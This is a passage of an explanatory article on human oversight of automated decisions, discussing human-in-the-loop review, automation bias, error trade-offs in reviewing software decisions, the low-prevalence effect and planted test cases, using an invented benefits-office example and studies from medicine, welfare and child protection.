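# Human oversight of automated decisions: staged autonomy, random checks and appeals

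## Automated decisions and the points at which a person can step in

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of keeping people involved when software decides something about a person, such as whether a family gets a benefit or a customer gets a loan. Organisations adopt such software largely for speed, but keep people involved because it makes mistakes, some of them serious for the person affected. They can do this in several ways, which catch different mistakes and differ in cost. Staff can approve every decision before it takes effect, or only the difficult ones. An organisation can start with full review and withdraw it in stages as the software passes set tests. Staff can also check a random sample of decisions afterwards, and the person affected can appeal to a human.

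An automated decision is a decision about a person or case that software makes or, in practice, settles. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, counts systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that learn from data (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025).

"Settles in practice" covers cases in which an employee formally decides but mostly follows the system's output. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that if people accept an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one and the organisation should treat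 it that way. Legal usage can be narrower. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), uses "automated decision-making" only for solely automated decisions with significant effects.

### From data to consequence

As a running example, suppose a cook applies to a benefits office for help with the rent. The office's software takes in data from the cook's form and from a wage record in which the employer has mistakenly entered two months' pay as one. The software compares the wage with the income limit and outputs "refuse". The decision takes effect when the office sends the refusal letter and no payment starts. The consequence comes later, when the cook falls behind with the rent.

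A person can act at several points along this chain, and what they can still achieve depends on how far the case has gone.

Before an automated decision takes effect, a reviewer (the person who checks it) can open the file, ring the employer and prevent a mistake. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential. The benefits office might require it for every claim, or it might rely on escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a person. The EDPS says, for example, that a welfare system should escalate a case when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. But a system can register high uncertainty about a case and still decide it, unless its designers have built in a way to escalate it.

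A supervisor can also watch the system while it runs and stop it if refusals suddenly double. This helps the cook only if the supervisor notices in time. After the letters have gone out, staff can recheck a random sample of decisions, but the cook's claim will probably not be in it. Finally, the cook can read the letter, see that the wage is wrong and ask for a human to look again. By then the refusal has taken effect. The office can pay the arrears, but it cannot undo any harm the delay has caused.

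Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, had the same kind of chain. Software matched tax records against the income people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, and discrepancies often turned into debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Employees had a chance to step in between the software's output and its effect, but this did little for the people who received the notices.

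### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. It has a human on the loop when decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and can intervene.

The metaphor is vague, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test: would the process still produce a decision if the person did nothing? They apply the test to two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux see a change in kind between these levels, though on the scale it is just one more increment of machine authority. If the reviewer at the benefits office were off sick, the letters would pile up unsent under an approval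 rule but would all go out unchecked under a veto rule.

A mandatory sign-off puts a human in the loop, even if that person clicks "approve" all day without judging anything. The term describes the person's position in the process, not the quality of their review. Baum and Laux point out that an attentive person on the loop may protect people better than an inattentive person in the loop.

They also usefully distinguish delays by whether the output has taken effect, rather than by the number of hours. Suppose the office's software decides claims overnight and a reviewer looks at them in the morning. If the letters wait for the reviewer, the reviewer can still change those decisions. If the letters went out at midnight, the review can improve only how the system handles later claims, unless the office reopens the old ones.

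People can also shape decisions in advance by setting limits on what a system may do. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. They count this as a form of on-the-loop control as long as someone keeps inspecting the results and revising the limits.

Some sources use the terms less strictly. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary of the 2019 guidelines, quotes a definition of human in the loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". A veto over each decision would meet that definition even if nobody ever used the veto.

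### Errors, overrides and automation bias

An error is a decision that a careful, fully informed person applying the same rules would have made differently. Refusing the cook's claim was an error, even though the software applied the income limit correctly to the figure it had, because a fully informed person would have known the real wage. A refusal under a harsh rule is not an error if the rule excludes the claimant.

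Official statistics often divide errors by cause instead. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) separates fraud and claimants' mistakes from "official error". The DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) defines official error as an incorrect payment to which nobody outside the responsible public bodies materially contributed. An incorrect payment caused by an employer's false wage entry would not count, although the result for the claimant is the same whoever caused the error.

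A reviewer's disagreement with the system is evidence of an error but not proof, because the reviewer may have less information than the system or may misread the file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that for many decisions it will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify the true outcome against which to judge a reviewer. Whether an applicant meets an income limit is relatively easy to check against payslips, but whether an applicant deserved a job interview is much harder to establish.

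A reviewer overrides the system by replacing its decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. But a false override replaces a correct decision with a wrong one, so review can add errors as well as remove them.

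Reviewers can also fail by agreeing too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking the available evidence. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) distinguish two forms in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong recommendation, as when a reviewer confirms the cook's refusal even though the correct payslips are in the file. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a reviewer approves an overpayment that the software did not flag. Article 14 defines automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. That definition omits reliance on the absence of an alert, and Laux and Ruschemeier call it legally expedient but scientifically simplified.

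### Correcting one case and learning about the system

If a reviewer rings the employer and fixes the cook's claim, one person gets the right decision, but the office learns almost nothing about how many other wage records contain the same fault. A study of a thousand past decisions could show how common the fault is, but it wouldn't directly help claimants outside the thousand.

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight works on aggregate data, often over days or weeks, and leads to changes such as retraining the system. Some faults are visible only at the systemic level. For instance, a reviewer reading one file at a time can hardly see whether a system treats one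 group of applicants worse than another. The two levels work best when connected, so that a radiologist who keeps finding the same mistake reports it to someone who can change the system.

The cases that reach a reviewer are a poor basis for judging the whole system, because something usually singled them out. The DWP therefore keeps its fraud investigations separate from its statistics. Investigators take up individual cases, often after a referral or a risk signal. The statistics come from a random sample of 13,043 claims for the year ending 2026, about 0.05% of the claims in payment for the benefits measured. The department warns readers not to compare the two sets of figures directly.

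### Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals

An organisation that decides applications can wrongly refuse or wrongly approve them, and it is much more likely to hear about the wrongful refusals. Someone wrongly refused an award gets a letter and no money, and has every reason to complain. Someone wrongly approved gets money and may well believe the award is correct, so they have little reason to question it. Wrongful approvals therefore stay hidden unless the organisation checks for them.

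Checks that sample only claims in payment can miss wrongful refusals. The DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments at 3.2% of spending (£9.9 billion) and underpayments at 0.4% (£1.2 billion). Because the DWP draws its sample from claims in payment, the underpayment figure covers people who received too little but not eligible people who received nothing because the department had refused them.

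The United States measures errors in its food assistance programme, SNAP, both in the amounts paid and in decisions to deny or cut off benefits. The payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% for fiscal 2025, according to the USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department. For denied or cut-off cases, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national error rate of 43.81% for fiscal 2024, with states ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. This rate includes procedural faults, such as an unclear notice about a correct denial, so it is not a rate of wrongful refusals. New Mexico HCA's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets a goal of 1% for these errors, but the state's rate the year before was 53.56%.

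The figures for the benefits office are invented, and later sections use them again to compare the forms of oversight on the same basis. The office decides 100,000 claims a year. It approves 80,000, of which 2% are wrong, and refuses 20,000, of which 10% are wrong.

| Decision | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 78,400 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Refusals | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
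| All decisions | 96,400 | 3,600 | 100,000 |

The office's overall error rate of 3.6% is not directly comparable with the similar British overpayment rate, because it is a share of decisions, not of money. Such measures can differ widely. On Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, the DWP found that overpayments affected 21% of claims but made up 8.5% of spending.

The 3.6% error rate also doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall. Refusals make up a fifth of the office's decisions and more than half of its errors (2,000 of 3,600). The error rate also depends on the denominator. One refusal in ten is wrong, but an entitled claimant has about a 2.5% chance of being refused, because 80,400 claimants are entitled to the benefit (the 78,400 whom the office rightly approved and the 2,000 whom it wrongly refused). Among the 19,600 who are not entitled, about 8.2% get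 the benefit anyway.

If the office relied on complaints alone, it could hear of at most the 2,000 wrongful refusals and probably none of the 1,600 wrongful approvals. If it sampled only claims in payment, as the DWP does, it would find an error rate of about 2% and miss every wrongful refusal. If it read every file, reviewers would see all 3,600 errors among 96,400 correct decisions, or about 27 correct decisions for each error.

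## Human approval of every decision

The most direct way to keep people involved is to have someone approve every decision before it takes effect. Many people want this. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked participants in an online experiment how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and the average answer was 75. But participants who could adjust the recommendations they received made slightly less accurate predictions than those who could not.

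### What the reviewer sees and may do

At the benefits office, a reviewer would open the cook's claim and see the software's proposed refusal, perhaps with the wage figure it was based on. No letter would go out until the reviewer had either confirmed the refusal or replaced it.

Prison staff in Catalonia use a screen much like this. A system called RisCanvi predicts how likely an inmate is to reoffend, and a staff member clicks one button to validate the assessment or another to modify it. Staff do not state their own view before they see the system's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that this order probably favours agreement, because the system's assessment anchors the staff member's.

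Some organisations make it harder for staff to disagree with an automated system than to agree with it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives the staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect a computed risk score. A screener can send a top-scoring case for investigation without a supervisor's approval, but needs that approval to close it (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

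Reviewers can also have less power to override a system than they appear to have. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to override it because they fear it will later prove right or feel unqualified to challenge it. Some reviewers have no power at all. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group Ofqual had set up could not change how the algorithm was applied.

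Reviewing every claim would also take a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, the benefits office's 100,000 claims would take nearly 17,000 hours a year, the work of roughly ten full-time employees. Two employees would have about two minutes per claim, which would not be enough time to call the cook's employer.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Whether approval helps depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are errors, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly override. For each decision reviewed, the reviewers remove d × e errors on average and add f × (1 − e). Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

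d × e > f × (1 − e)

At the benefits office, the error rate e is 3.6%, so 100,000 decisions include 3,600 errors and 96,400 correct decisions. If reviewers caught 30% of the errors and wrongly overrode 1% of the correct decisions, they would correct 1,080 errors but introduce 964 new ones. Reviewing all 100,000 decisions would therefore remove a net 116 errors, or one for every 862 files.

The false override rate, f, matters because correct decisions outnumber errors by about 27 to 1. To break even, reviewers must be about 27 times as likely to override an error as to override a correct decision. If f rose from 1% to 1.2%, the office would be better off without reviewers. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal d and f, and so does harm whenever the system is right more than half the time.

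Rearranging the condition gives e > f / (d + f). With these reviewers, the threshold is an error rate of about 3.2%. If the office improved its software until only 1.8% of decisions were wrong, and the reviewers performed as before, they would correct 540 errors and introduce 982 new ones. A review step that helped at first can therefore become harmful just because the software improves.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. Combining them lowered performance where the AI outperformed the people and raised it where the AI did not.

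The formula also counts every error alike, which hides a problem for the benefits office. If the reviewers have the same d and f for refusals and approvals, the result looks like this:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Corrected by reviewers | −600 | −480 | −1,080 |
| Created by reviewers | +784 | +180 | +964 |
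| After review | 2,184 | 1,300 | 3,484 |

Total errors fall, but wrongful refusals rise by 184. Most claims are correct approvals, so even a 1% false override rate produces many new refusals. If the office introduced review to protect people like the cook, it would end up wrongly refusing more of them.

### Measured rates from a medical study

Few studies publish enough data to work out all three rates. One that does is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026). The team built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could change their own. With CORA's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

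The counts in the study imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians managed with its help. If the physicians are treated as reviewers of CORA, they caught 31 of its 92 errors, so d was about 34%. But they finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so f was about 10%. Overall, they made 36 more errors than CORA alone.

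These physicians caught errors at about the rate assumed for the benefits office, but their false override rate was ten times as high. The comparison probably favors the assistant. The questions came from public test sets, which the underlying language model may have seen in training, and a doctor answering them cannot examine the patient. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, CORA with a closely related model scored only 62.2%. The answer formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but a system that errs that often leaves a reviewer far more errors to correct.

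In yes-or-no decisions, overrides meet the break-even condition only if more than half of them are right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that when clinicians disagreed with the AI's diagnosis and rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases. Some of the other 71 may have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. The same clinicians still benefited greatly from the AI's advice. After seeing it, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Evidence that AI helps doctors is often taken as evidence that doctors catch the AI's mistakes, which is a separate claim.

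### How faulty advice affects reviewers

In other experiments, researchers plant errors in the advice to see how often people catch them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

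Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations (an adjusted difference of 14 points), and its first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%.

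NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, which was optional. If the group with faulty advice did as well as the other group on its three cases with sound advice, it must still have chosen the right diagnosis about 62% of the time on the three with faulty advice, so the physicians did not simply copy it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with faulty advice than with sound advice, but not whether they would have done better alone.

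*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians trusted an AI system's wrong classifications even after seeing results that contradicted them. The system classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients one after another and saw the results, which showed that both groups responded identically. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

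Checking the evidence sometimes persuades a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each of CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. The difference is large, but the numbers are small.

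### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, where a reviewer follows a wrong output without looking at the evidence, from strong automation bias, where the reviewer looks at the evidence but still defers to the system. Suppose the cook's payslips are in the file. Confirming the refusal without opening them would be the weak form. It would be the strong form if the reviewer opened them, saw that the wage was half the figure in the software, and still confirmed the refusal because "the system must know something".

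The two forms are linked to different explanations. One is that people use the system's output as a shortcut because checking takes effort, and the other is that they trust the system more than its record warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence and regard the strong form as a surrender of the judgement that the reviewer has a duty to exercise.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether a reviewer skipped the evidence or read it and deferred. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake. These figures don't show how many pilots never looked at the instruments and how many looked but trusted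 the checklist more. The benefits office would have the same problem, since a signed refusal looks the same in both cases. It would need to know whether its reviewers had opened the payslips, because extra time helps someone who has been skipping them but may do little for someone who reads them and defers.

Both forms require that the reviewer have access to contradictory evidence. If the cook's file contains only the wrong wage, a reviewer who confirms the refusal has not shown automation bias, though the claimant is no better off. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases in which the workload makes checking impossible. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in the Gaza war. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths are not due to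 automation bias, and the fault lies in how the military used the system.

### Overriding the wrong decisions

Frequent disagreement does not necessarily make someone a better reviewer. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 292 people predicted American students' maths test results from short profiles. They received a recommended score from either a statistical model or another person, both off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the recommendation became the final answer. The other 184 could change it and did so 63% of the time, so they were not approving recommendations automatically.

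Participants' changes did not improve the predictions. The average error was 18.0 percentiles when they could adjust the recommendation and 17.4 when they could not. They changed the least accurate quarter of recommendations less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts when they did. This is probably because they had only the profile that the model had already used, and nothing in it showed which recommendations were bad. Most participants were students with no particular expertise in the task, so professionals might do better.

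*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment here, which did use professionals. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

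One group chose without help. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Yet they did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice,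 rather than automation bias.

The professionals could resist a system's advice and still absorb its prejudice because they were not resisting the prejudice itself. They overrode the fair AI partly to choose applicants who matched their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose 2023 work on public-sector decisions Gaudeul and colleagues cite, call this "selective adherence", meaning that people rely on advice when it fits what they already believe. A benefits reviewer with a low opinion of restaurant workers might approve the cook's refusal but query an identical one for a nurse. Such a reviewer would override the system often enough to appear careful, but would leave the errors against restaurant workers in place.

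In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### Overrides outside the laboratory

An agreement rate means little unless one knows how often the system is wrong. Staff in Catalonia's prisons agree with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, which looks like rubber-stamping but is not enough to prove it. The reviewers in the benefits office example agree with the software 98% of the time, overriding 2,044 decisions out of 100,000, and still reduce errors slightly.

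Only about 18% of RisCanvi's predictions that an inmate will reoffend prove correct. A careful person with the same file might have judged the risk the same way, so a failed prediction is not always an error. Still, staff disagree with the tool in only about one in 31 assessments, and one would expect more disagreement when it is so unreliable about who will reoffend.

The best evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes on the job comes from Allegheny County. Its screening tool, introduced in August 2016, combines administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. Because of a technical fault, some of the records wrongly came through as zeros, and screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

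The screeners used the tool, since their decisions followed the scores more closely after its introduction than before, but they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, against 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real risk, and had not just happened to agree with the true score.

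Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 57% of the cases mistakenly given the top-risk flag for investigation, only somewhat lower than the 66% for all cases with that flag. This may be partly because they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several features of the job that may explain why these screeners did better than the participants in most experiments. The screeners heard the call itself and could open the original records, including the ones that the tool had misread. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The study could not vary these conditions one at a time, so it cannot show which of them mattered, or whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. But the screeners clearly had access to separate information, while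 people in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only what the model had. At the benefits office, a reviewer would need to see the payslips, not just the wage record, to catch the cook's error.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when the reviewers do not. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If that assumption is wrong, the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system and point to the reviewer as the safeguard, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the system harms someone. By this argument, the benefits office might never have bought its software without being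 able to promise that a person would check each refusal.

The law can add to the temptation because, as Wilson and colleagues note, some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that adds a reviewer, even one who does nothing, may appear to have escaped them. The EU's AI Act addresses the quality of review by naming automation bias, but it requires only that providers enable reviewers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty falls on the companies that supply the systems, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisations that use them. The trial in Pakistan also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since physicians trained to evaluate AI output still did worse when given faulty advice.

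The main reply to Green is that review can work, as it did for many of the underestimated cases in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the loop can guard against harm from erroneous recommendations, and that full automation would have removed this protection. Any statistical system will make mistakes, and technical faults like the one in Allegheny are always possible. An office that abolished review because the average reviewer adds little would have no reviewers when its wage data became corrupted. The corruption would suddenly raise e in the formula, and reviewers who had been doing slight harm would become valuable.

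This is a good argument for review under certain conditions, but not for a rule that only requires a reviewer. An employee with two minutes and one wage figure would satisfy such a rule as fully as the Allegheny screeners would. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has to show that review works. Green wants to shift the main burden from individual reviewers to institutional oversight. Before presenting its reviewers to the public as a safeguard, the benefits office would have to show that they have the payslips, the time and the authority to change a refusal, and that they remove more errors than they add.

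Even the Allegheny case gives Green some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown the data behind each score. Instead, they worked around wrong scores one call at a time while the tool kept producing them. Their judgement protected some of the children involved, but the tool couldn't be repaired until someone discovered the fault.

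## Keeping reviewers alert and independent

The reviewers at the benefits office, who catch 30% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, barely reduce the number of errors. The office could change how they work to try to raise the share of errors they catch, d in the break-even formula, but most such changes can also affect the false override rate, f.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this with an on-screen search task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that later experiments found the same pattern in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage and cancers in mammograms.

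*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found strong support for the idea that people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become worse at recognising them. When targets were rare, people shifted towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things. Expertise made no significant difference. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

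For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. Prevalence was not the only difference between the settings, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe a real patient depends on them.

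The prevalence effect makes review harder as software improves. At the benefits office, about one file in 28 contains an error. If better software halved the error rate to 1.8%, that would become one in 56. Suppose the reviewers then demanded more evidence before overriding a decision, and caught only 20% of errors. If they were still as good at telling errors from correct decisions, signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, implies that f would fall too, from 1% to about 0.4%. They would correct 360 errors a year, down from 1,080, and introduce about 400.

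Evans and colleagues point out that it is often sensible to demand more evidence for rare events. This becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

Reading a benefits file is also different from searching an image, and reviewers might even err in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people counted more items as part of it. When they did get feedback, they became stricter instead. Benefits reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so as real errors became rarer they might start to see errors in sound decisions, which would raise f.

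### Planted test cases

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some for them to find. Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training. The EDPS recommends the technique for people who oversee automated decisions.

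Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted cases on students who were looking for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, mixing 50 planted targets with 150 ordinary screens raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when students had two letters to find and the researchers planted only one, students became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often and did not inspect more of the screen.

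People seem to adjust both to how often each kind of target appears and to how often they find anything. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the benefits office planted only misread wages, its reviewers would probably get better at checking wages and no better at noticing a wrong household size. The office would have to plant many kinds of error, but it can plant only those someone has thought of.

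False alarms are the other difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues tried in the laboratory. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they increased false alarms too. The same approach looked better with professionals in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013). Screeners who were given a run of images with many banned objects found more of them, and the improvement lasted when banned objects became rare again, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

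Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether reading images with planted targets was a better use of time than a second reader. The participants, mostly students, took part in simulated breast screening. One person read each image instead of two, and the time saved was spent on images with planted targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, participants found more of the real targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

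The benefits office could tolerate far less than that. If planted errors raised d from 30% to 40% but also raised f from 1% to 1.5%, the reviewers would correct 1,440 errors and introduce 1,446, and the office would lose its small net gain.

Planted cases are still useful for measuring reviewers, because the office knows the right answers. With 100 planted errors, the office could estimate d to within about nine percentage points. To estimate f, it would also need to plant correct decisions. It would have to make sure that no planted file produced a letter or a payment.

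### Judging before seeing the output

In judgement-first review, the reviewer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the software's output. The EDPS says that some AI-assisted radiology works this way and that the delay can help reduce automation bias. For non-urgent tasks, it also suggests using the recorded decisions to detect the bias.

Recording a judgement doesn't make people stick to it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered alone before they saw CORA's answer, and some still gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Answering alone first may still have helped, since physicians who had already seen CORA's answer might never have reached the right one. But an organisation that wants independent judgements has to act on the first answer before the reviewer can change it. The benefits office could, for example, send a colleague every file on which the reviewer's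 first answer differed from the software's.

The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job, as if the office had no software. At ten minutes a claim, that would again take about ten full-time employees. Judgement-first review also does not help when the file is bad, such as when it contains only the cook's mistaken wage record.

### Workload and minimum times

Reviewers with too many cases cannot judge them independently, whatever order they work in. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades.

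A cap on the number of files gives reviewers the chance to check properly. A minimum time per file is easier to enforce, but the evidence for it is weak. According to Chen and Howe, a compulsory delay can prevent misses in easy searches, where people press "absent" too quickly, but longer search times do not reduce misses in difficult ones. Becker and colleagues report that showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help either.

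At the benefits office, a timer that locked the "approve" button for two minutes might stop some careless clicks, but it would not make reviewers open the payslips. The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question. As the EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

### A second reader

Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. The EDPS calls such arrangements the "four-eyes principle" and describes two versions. The second person can review the first person's decision, or each can decide without knowing what the other thinks. Deciding separately keeps one reader's judgement from influencing the other's.

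What a second reader achieves depends heavily on the rule for combining the two opinions. Suppose that every reviewer at the benefits office catches 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. For 100,000 decisions, the results would be:

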